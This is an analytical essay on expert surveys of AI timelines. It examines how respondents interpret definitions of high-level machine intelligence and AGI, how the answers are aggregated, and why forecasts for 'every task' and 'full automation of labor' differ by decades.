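# Finding out what experts mean when they answer AI timeline surveys

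## How timeline surveys work and how an expert arrives at an answer

In an October 2023 survey, the pooled answers of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that they could take over every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated capability, given as years, probabilities or both. Researchers have surveyed experts for such forecasts since at least 2009, and people often quote the results as the date of "human-level AI". Both dates above come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023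 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

### The two definitions

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents were told that machines reach HLMI when they can, without human help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to set aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the date is for when machines could do the work, whether or not any employer uses them. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

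The 2116 date is for full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do it without human help and "better and more cheaply" than people, with the same exception for jurors and the same four words about feasibility. The last sentence of the definition refers to an occupation as a task, requiring only that machines "could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. Read literally, this leaves little room for HLMI to come decades before FAOL. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising for this reason, because machines that can do every task would seem to have automated every occupation already, or to be close to doing so.

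### Who answers, and what they see

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could find contact details for who had published the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that it contacted around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers paid participants and sent many reminders so that the answers would not come mainly from people with strong views.

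A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. Some groups responded less than others. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint on the 2023 round, found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have produced a somewhat earlier date for HLMI, by a few years at most.

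AI Impacts asked each respondent only some of the questions, chosen at random, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about FAOL. Because the questions were assigned at random, the gap between the two dates cannot come from having asked two different kinds of people.

Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two answer formats. Half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and wrote down how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and wrote down how likely the milestone was by each. Each respondent kept the same format throughout, to limit confusion.

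### From three numbers to one date

Either way a respondent hands over three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose somebody gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts treat these as three points on a curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100% as the years pass, and they fit a gamma distribution to them, a standard curve for waiting times with one parameter for its shape and one for its stretch. Write F₁(t) for the first respondent's fitted probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, F₂(t) for the second's, and so on. The aggregate forecast is the plain mean of these curves:

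F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which was 24 years after the survey for HLMI and 93 years after it for FAOL. The averaging alone makes this date less straightforward than it looks, and the choice of a gamma curve also affects it.

The survey's 50% year, 2047, need not be a year that any researcher named. Three respondents whose curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047 average 50%, and so do three respondents who are all at 50%. The survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could likewise mean that every researcher gives it about a 10% chance, or that one in ten is almost certain and the rest give it almost no chance. Two researchers could also agree entirely about how AI will develop but interpret "every task" differently. If one takes it to mean work done at a computer and is at 80% in 2047, while the other includes plumbing and is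 at 20%, their average is also 50%, even though neither thinks 2047 is the 50% year under either definition.

The other relevant survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has put a new set of questions to a standing panel each month since June 2025. At launch its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their answers in writing, and these explanations came to 1.7 million words over the first three waves. Keeping the same panel also makes it possible to see whether individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that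 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and the eighth wave, which shared a question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

In that eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. AGI is a label for broadly human-level AI and has no agreed definition. The closeness of 2050 to ESPAI's 2047 doesn't show that experts agree, because LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, the question was about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year is conditional on that happening before 2100. Also, 2050 is the median of individual answers, while 2047 is the point where an averaged curve crosses 50%.

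### How one researcher gets to a number

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, forming a judgement, and fitting the judgement to the answer format. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out this scheme in 1984. Every step is fairly short for a question such as how often someone saw a doctor last year, but all four are harder for a forecast of HLMI.

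A hypothetical computer-vision researcher opens the survey in October 2023 and is assigned the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question. She has to decide what would count. She may take "every task" to mean the work she sees each day, such as writing code and papers, or she may include wiring a house. "Feasibility" could mean that such machines are running in a laboratory, or only that someone could build them. AI Impacts defined feasibility for 39 narrower tasks elsewhere in the survey (a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year if it chose to), but the HLMI definition doesn't include this explanation. She may well choose an interpretation without noticing that there are others. Respondents can also miss explicit instructions. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought in 2024 that some respondents might be reading FAOL as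 requiring adoption, contrary to its plain wording.

What the respondent remembers next depends on which tasks she has decided the question covers. If she counts house wiring, she thinks of robots; if not, she may think of ChatGPT, which was less than a year old at the time. She will probably also draw heavily on her own field. Respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, and 60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said the first half. Few can have already had a settled opinion to recall. Only about one in ten said they had thought "a great deal", the top answer, about a related subject, the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

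One way an expert might make her estimate is to ask how much of the distance to human level her field has covered since she joined it, then project the rest at the same speed. AI Impacts asked respondents for that fraction, and the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from direct questions about HLMI. This is consistent with experts extrapolating from their own area of AI, but doesn't prove that they do. If they do, they are using the date for human-level performance in one area, such as computer vision, as the date for machines doing every task, which is a much larger achievement.

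By now her judgement may amount to "a couple of decades, perhaps a lot longer for manual trades". The form has three boxes for years, so she writes 5, 20 and 60. A colleague with the same hunch who gets the fixed-years version has to state how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats yield systematically different dates. AI Impacts also discusses the concern that respondents who are not used to thinking in probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller.

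Experts may return to earlier steps. For example, someone stuck on the year for 90% may reconsider what "every task" was meant to include, and either change the other two answers or leave them as they are.

### Meaning, belief and accuracy

When two researchers give different dates, they may have understood the question differently, or they may have understood it the same way and hold different beliefs about AI. Whether either belief is accurate is a separate question, and each of these possibilities needs different evidence. Most of the argument over the quality of ESPAI has been about whether the people who answered resemble the people who did not. Payments, a vague invitation and checks on non-respondents all help with that, but they don't address differences in how people understood the question. Even if the sample were perfectly representative and everyone answered sincerely, half the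 respondents could have had only office work in mind.

As one precaution, AI Impacts checked how people understood the questions while drafting them. Test respondents took the survey and said aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were answering it. The published forecasts still hint that "every task" is a loose phrase. In the 2023 round, the even-odds date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, three years later than the even-odds date for machines doing every task. With about 250 answers per task, the difference may be noise, and a respondent could argue that no human worker has such a problem as a task. But the same gap would appear if people answering about "every task" pictured ordinary work and left out the hardest things anyone attempts.

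Belief is difficult to isolate for a similar reason. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI will arrive differed from that of a typical colleague in the field. Of these, 44% answered "not much," 46% "a moderate amount," and 10% "a lot." An answer of "a lot" could come from someone who expects slower progress than colleagues do, or from someone who expects exactly the same progress but has a stricter idea of what HLMI requires.

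Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the predictions should not be taken as "a reliable guide to objective truth". That seems right, but what the respondents meant still matters, because a forecast can only be right or wrong about a definite event. The eighth LEAP wave asked about one such event, which anyone can check against a benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR. The benchmark measures the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that AI models complete with 80% success. The median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, the forecast already looked low.

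Nobody has the job of ruling on whether HLMI has arrived. By 2043, machines might outdo every office worker but still be unable to wire a house. Our computer-vision researcher, who wrote 20 years for the 50% mark, would then look well calibrated if she had office work in mind and too hasty if she meant all work. Her three numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which she meant.

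## The points on which a question about human-level AI can be read differently

Some ways to misread a timeline question are visible in its wording, so it makes sense to look for them before interviewing anyone. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how hard it was to word such a question for their 2012–2013 survey. They found "human-level" too elusive, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (ESPAI later used the same name, HLMI, for a much more demanding milestone.) One expert still wrote back unable to say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also came to regret "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people are in. If a tenth of all professions employed 60% of workers, a machine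 that mastered only those professions would be HLMI on the second reading but far from it on the first.

Using the familiar label "AGI" would not have helped. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that only 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to know what the letters stand for.

### A checklist

Eight points are worth checking in any question about human-level AI. If the wording doesn't settle one of them, each respondent has to.

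1. What share of tasks must machines manage? "Most", "90%" and "every" may be decades apart if the last few per cent are the hardest. The pool of tasks matters too, since people can do many things that nobody pays for.
2. Which human do they have to match? It could be a typical person, a typical worker in that job, someone in the top tenth, or the best in the world. A typical person can't perform surgery at all, so "as well as a typical human" is a very low bar for a surgeon's job if taken literally.
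3. Does physical work count?
4. Is there a cost limit? A machine that does a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's fee passes some definitions and fails others.
5. Does one system have to do everything? A thousand specialised programs could cover every occupation between them without any of them being able to do two.
6. May people help, for example by checking the output or breaking the work into steps?
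7. Is the date for when machines could do the work, or for when they are doing it? Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate the first existence of a capability from its use in widespread products, and both from measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, they note, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They also warn that AI may spread much faster.
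8. Who decides that it has happened? In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy declares that a current model meets the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

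The checklist doesn't work for definitions based on economic results. METR mentions two: $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Thresholds like these are easier to check, but they leave the level of capability almost entirely unspecified, because a fairly narrow product with enough customers could earn $100 billion.

### Eight definitions and their dates

In April 2026, LEAP gave its panel an unusually detailed definition of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system had to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation.

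LEAP's definition of AGI is harder to meet than ESPAI's HLMI in some ways and easier in others. A system that did all office work superbly but couldn't wire a house would be AGI for LEAP but would fall short of HLMI's "every task". Cheap machines that beat ordinary workers at everything, but not the top tenth, might count as HLMI, depending on what "human workers" means, but would not be AGI for LEAP. So we can't rank the two milestones by difficulty and expect their dates to follow the same order.

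The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. An expert who held all these median views would put the unconditional chance at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so this expert's unconditional 50% year would fall between 2050 and 2065.

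*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. "Collectively" means that the tasks can be divided among many systems, a point most definitions leave to the reader. Because the comparison is with people paid to do each task, machines that perform surgery are compared with surgeons rather than with people in general.

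In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) base their definition on human psychology rather than on work. To count as AGI, a system must match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" in ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of a total score. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, up from 27% for GPT-4, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could therefore reach 90% without being able to retain what it learns from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues give no date for AGI and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

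The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a very high bar in a single occupation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026 they all expected this to happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

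Legg's "minimal AGI" is much more modest. In an interview excerpted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, he describes an agent able to "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

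The first table lists definitions of what machines must be able to do, the date forecast for each, and when the forecasters gave that date. For the four surveys, the date is the year when the aggregate forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparison | Physical work | Cost limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | Not stated | None | 2040 (2012–13) |
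| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | Not stated | None | 2060 (2019) |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task | Human workers | Not stated | Cheaper than workers | 2047 (2023) |
| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Five times human labor | 2050, if before 2100 (2026) |
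| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognitive ability | Well-educated adult | Excluded | None | No date |
| SAR, AI Futures Project | AI research | Best human researchers | Not stated | Not stated | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | Typical cognitive tasks | Typical person | Excluded | None | Over 50% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| AGI, Hassabis | Full range of cognitive abilities | Up to Einstein | Excluded | None | 2028–29 (October 2026) |

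The second table covers the other four points, where the definitions leave more unsaid.

| Definition | One system or many | Human help | Feasible or in use | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | One | Not stated | Exists | Nobody |
| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | Many | Not stated | Exists | Nobody |
| HLMI, ESPAI | Not stated | None | Feasible | Nobody |
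| AGI, LEAP | One | Not stated | On sale | Most of the panel |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | One | Not stated | Exists | Anyone who runs the tests |
| SAR, AI Futures Project | Not stated | None | Exists | Nobody |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | One | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
| AGI, Hassabis | One | Not stated | Not stated | Proposed Einstein test |

### Why the dates don't line up with the definitions

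ESPAI gives 2047 for "every task", while the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives 2060 for 90% of tasks. The definitions don't explain this difference, because the harder milestone has the earlier date. The obvious explanation is that ESPAI asked four years later, after ChatGPT. ESPAI's own date for HLMI moved just as far, from 2060 to 2047, between its 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though the question stayed the same.

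The results also depend on who answers. Müller and Bostrom asked the same question of people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median 50% year was 2040 for the first group and 2050 for the second. Conference attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses, so they strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The last three dates in the first table each come from one or a few people, all of whom work on advanced AI or on forecasting it.

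Zhang and colleagues made a comparison that looks cleaner by giving 49 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 its HLMI question again, with the original wording. This group's 50% year was 2076, 16 years later than the 2060 from newly contacted researchers, who got the easier definition. The wording may well explain some of the gap. But in 2016 the same 49 people had already given a later year than the whole sample, 2062 compared with 2058, so they may simply have been a more cautious group. With so few people, even the group's own shift from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

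In the same survey, a change of definition makes a trend harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe expert opinion as stable because the 50% year was 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. But the 2016 respondents were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, while the new respondents in 2019 were forecasting machines that do 90% of economically relevant tasks, with no cost limit. If the respondents took full account of this difference, the stable date would mean that experts had become more pessimistic. They may instead have paid little attention to the details and answered a general question about human-level AI both times, and the two dates are consistent with either explanation.

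### When a summary changes the level

A summary may misstate even a careful definition. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the LEAP results describes AGI as a commercial system beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The panel's definition required only the 90th percentile. In a profession of 100,000 people, 10,000 are above the 90th percentile and only one is the best. The footnote also omits the cost limit and the requirement to cover every non-physical occupation. Quoting the panel's 2050 forecast with the footnote's definition therefore misreports what the panel predicted.

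The abstract of the paper by Zhang and colleagues refers to "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", which omits both the 90% figure and the restriction to economically relevant tasks. Within one post, Lifland and colleagues describe another of their milestones, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, first as AIs that can automate all white-collar work and a little later as AIs that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The first description might require only AIs as good as ordinary office workers, while the second could include surgery. Their forecast of a 35–65% chance before 2028 would probably be different for each.

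### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Sarma and colleagues write that "much apparent disagreement about AGI timelines reflects definitional differences". This is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin.

Their main numerical evidence is ESPAI's 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor. But the gap is a difference between questions, and the claim is about disagreement between experts. Sarma and colleagues also misdescribe both milestones. They say that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although ESPAI told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption. In one chapter they attribute Müller and Bostrom's definition, with its "most human professions", to ESPAI's HLMI. (Large language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers then checked it.)

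They also imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and point out that both could be right. That is true, but it doesn't show how many real disputes are like this. They cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations depended heavily on how the participants defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had, which is evidence about recommendations rather than dates. Finally, they suggest that forecasting platforms produce earlier dates than surveys partly because a platform has to pick a narrow, checkable target. The community forecast on one such platform, Metaculus, was about 2033 in early 2026. The narrow target probably contributes, but the people on Metaculus also differ from those who answer surveys.

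None of this measures how much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same definition. Sarma and colleagues accept that substantial disagreement would remain, and results from LEAP, whose panelists all get the same wording, support this. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts still accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, with each expert's own uncertainty making up the rest. When asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Some of them may have interpreted "substantially assist" differently, but this is unlikely to explain most of a gap of 50 percentage points.

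Differences in definition can also hide disagreement. Legg and Hassabis both seem to expect AGI in about 2028, but Hassabis means something closer to what Legg calls "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, which would put it around 2031 to 2034, several years after Hassabis's date. The gap may be smaller now, as Legg has become a little more confident since that interview. In November 2026, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that figure as his provisional estimate.

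Legg based both dates on the same beliefs about AI, so the three to six years between them are entirely due to the difference in capability level. The dates also show how a question that just says "AGI" can be ambiguous. Legg is a director of the DeepMind Institute, whose launch essay, Constantin reports, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. If a survey asked for his AGI timeline without defining AGI, Legg could reasonably give the date for minimal AGI, as he does in interviews, or the later date that fits his institute's definition.

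## How far the date moves when "tasks" becomes "occupations"

Legg meant his two AGI dates to differ, but the 69-year gap between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) was unintended. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the survey's first round, lists the question about occupations as one of three ways to get a forecast of HLMI. The other two were to ask about HLMI directly and to extrapolate from recent progress in each respondent's field. In 2023 those two methods gave dates within five years of each other, while the question about occupations gave a far later date.

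### The gap in each round

The table follows the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues, which covers the rounds up to 2023. Each date is the year when the averaged curve reaches the stated probability. The 2016 sample sizes include invalid answers.

| Round | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI answers | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 2025 | 2036 | 259 | 97 |
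| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 2029 | 2050 | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 2027 | 2037 | 1,714 | 774 |

(The running text of the same article has 2136 for FAOL in 2016, but 2138 matches the 122 years in the original paper.)

In 2023, a 50% chance of FAOL was 93 years away and a 50% chance of HLMI was 24 years away, a ratio of about 3.9. The ratio was 2.7 in 2016 and 3.7 in 2022. For a 10% chance, the 2023 figures were 14 years for FAOL and 4 for HLMI, a gap of only 10 years but a similar ratio of 3.5.

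The FAOL date has also moved much more between surveys than the HLMI date. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% year for FAOL moved 26 years later, while the year for HLMI hardly changed. By 2023 both were earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Some of this is probably noise, since so few people dated FAOL in 2016, but the drop after 2022 looks real. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimated an average drop of 38 years in the 50% date for FAOL, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years, after trimming extreme answers.

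AI Impacts has now published the results of its 2024 round, which it still described as "coming soon" in October 2025. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that at least some dates moved earlier again. That wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, since both dates became much earlier between 2022 and 2023 and the ratio between them rose slightly.

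### Why the order is odd

Since machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, HLMI ought to bring FAOL with it. FAOL could arrive first, because people also do things that belong to no occupation, but it could not arrive later. For any year t, then,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL should come before HLMI, but the answers put it much later. HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. FAOL doesn't reach even 20% until 2051 in Adamczewski's (2024) rerun of AI Impacts' method on the 2023 answers, published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, noticed the problem in the first round, writing in *Some survey results!* (2017) that FAOL is "logically required to be before HLMI".

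No individual respondent broke the rule, because AI Impacts asked some people about HLMI and others, chosen at random, about FAOL.

The argument assumes that an occupation is nothing more than its tasks, which is a weak step. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two "debatable". Someone who thinks a manager has responsibilities that nobody could write down as tasks can consistently expect HLMI to come first.

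### Whether averaging or "never" answers create the gap

The gap also appears in respondents' raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting and averaging behind the published dates. The next table gives the median number of years among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The 2016 figures are from Grace and the 2023 figures are from Adamczewski.

| Probability | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
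|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

The median answers for when HLMI and FAOL each reach a 50% chance are 50 years apart in both rounds. The published dates, which come from combining everyone's answers into one curve, are 77 and 69 years apart. Combining the answers therefore seems to widen the gap, but most of the gap is already in the medians. In 2023, the median respondent gave HLMI 20 years, while only about 15% of respondents gave FAOL 20 years or less.

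The gap also appears among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, their median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for FAOL. In 2016, the medians were 10% and 0.01%.

A few respondents wrote that FAOL would never become likely, and in 2023 AI Impacts entered 100 million years for each such answer. This greatly raises the plain mean of the answers, which is 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. If "never" answers account for nearly all of that mean, then about 0.8% of these respondents (784,000 / 100,000,000), or about three people, gave one. AI Impacts averages probabilities, not years, so three curves stuck at zero among 774 lower the average by only 0.2 percentage points, which might delay the 50% date by a year or so. Grace and colleagues report that their results didn't depend on the number they used for "never".

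Zeros in the fixed-years format matter more. At least 15% of those respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years, and the median answer was 10%. The form didn't ask about any later year, so for most of these people the year when FAOL reaches a 50% chance is extrapolated from the fitted curve. For this reason alone, the 2116 date is less reliable than the 2047 date.

Adamczewski also found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 split into two large clusters of respondents, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average therefore passes through 50% at a time when few individual forecasts are near 50%. The HLMI forecasts don't split like this in any year he looked at. We would expect this split if some people took FAOL to mean something much harder than others did, but people who shared one reading and held opposite views about AI would produce the same pattern.

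### How else the two questions differ

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their assumptions as well as their definitions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. FAOL respondents could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research.

FAOL also comes at the end of a series of questions, while the HLMI question has no such build-up. Respondents first say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it before giving one for FAOL.

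The questions also differ in the fixed-years format, where HLMI respondents give probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and FAOL respondents for 10, 20 and 50. This began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable. It can't explain the gap, which is just as clear among people who answered in the other format.

### What could explain the gap

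Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. In the 2024 preprint they suggest several possibilities, and say two of them, about physical work and adoption, came from their experience testing the questions. The 2025 article leaves out both. If any of these explanations is right, the answers AI Impacts already has should contain some evidence of it.

#### Expected disruption

The chance of a disaster halting AI research, which HLMI respondents had to ignore, could explain the whole gap only if FAOL respondents thought such a disaster at least 80% likely within 40 years. In 2023 the median HLMI respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and so at least 50% within 40. The median FAOL respondent gave only a 10% chance of FAOL within 40 years. If the two groups disagreed about nothing else, the risk of disaster would have to lower the chance from at least 50% to 10%, and 0.5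 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1.

The pattern of the answers doesn't fit disruption as an explanation either. Disruption should affect the earliest dates least, because there is less time for it to happen. Yet the wait for a 10% chance is eight times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, while the wait for a 90% chance is only twice as long. People who expected research to stop for good should also have answered "never" for the 90% date, but only about 1% of the FAOL respondents did.

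#### Physical work

Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Someone dating HLMI would then picture a machine that does everything at a desk, and someone dating FAOL would remember plumbers. If manual work is what holds FAOL back, manual jobs should dominate the answers about the last occupation to go. AI Impacts sorted the 2023 answers into the categories of O*NET, an American database of occupations, and these were the five most common:

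| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Construction, repair and farming are missing. Healthcare includes surgeons and others who work with their hands, but the two largest categories consist mostly of people who do mental work.

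The dates for narrower tasks also make it unlikely that physical work accounts for most of the gap. In 2023, respondents asked about installing the electrical wiring in a new house gave machines an even chance of doing it within 17 years, 7 years sooner than HLMI. If experts expect robots to wire houses before machines can do every task, reminding them that "every task" includes wiring shouldn't delay their HLMI dates by decades. Physical work may still explain some individuals' answers, as the question testing suggests.

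#### Adoption

The dates that respondents gave for individual occupations in 2016 leave little room for decades of slow adoption. They gave even odds that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027 and retail salespeople by 2031, which were 11 and 15 years away. A respondent might take "full automation of labor" to mean an economy in which nobody has a job, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. But anyone who reads the occupation questions this way should add years for regulation and investment to every job on the list.

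People might start misreading only when they reach the phrase itself, at the end of the series. If so, they should give FAOL a much later date than the occupation they have just named as one of the last to be automated. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could compare the two dates for each respondent.

There is already a sign that the gap opens earlier in the series. Grace and colleagues broke down the 2016 answers by where respondents had taken their first degree. The 50% date for replacing AI researchers was 80 years away for people from Europe, 109 for people from Asia and 124 for people from North America. Meanwhile the HLMI group expected machines to do every task, which presumably includes AI research, in 45 years. So the dates had already moved far apart before anyone had to think about all labor. And because AI research involves little physical work, this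 also counts against the previous explanation. (Respondents from Asia dated full automation at 104 years, five years before AI researchers, which is impossible if AI research is an occupation. With so few answers this may be noise.)

#### Thinking through hard cases

If AI Impacts had assigned the questions about occupations to the computer-vision researcher who opened the survey in October 2023, she would have had to think about what surgeons do all day, then about her own job, and then about whether any job is even harder to automate. After writing 80 years for that last job, she could hardly write 20 for all jobs together. On this explanation, people give HLMI an earlier date because its question doesn't make them search for the hardest task.

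If people do base their FAOL date on their hardest example, the dates for both should move together from one survey round to the next, and they roughly did. Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed average date for a 50% chance fell by 38 years for FAOL, 32 for the respondent's own choice of last occupation and 22 for AI researchers. It fell by only 6 years for surgeons and 3 for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. This is weak evidence, because a change of outlook tends to move distant dates by more years than near ones anyway.

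The write-in answers also suggest that respondents drew their hardest examples from their own work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, which is their own field, and they had just given dates for automating the work of AI researchers. They may know the difficulties of their own job best, or it may simply have been on their minds. Some may have reasoned that people will need to build the machines that replace everyone else. Respondents also had trouble with the question about AI researchers itself. In the fixed-probabilities format, about one in ten left it blank, the highest share for any question in the survey.

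#### Occupations as more than their tasks

A job involves choosing what to do next, noticing when a plan has failed and taking responsibility for the result. Respondents may doubt that a machine able to do each task on a list could also do these things. If so, they should give a later date for an occupation than for its tasks, even when those tasks are hard.

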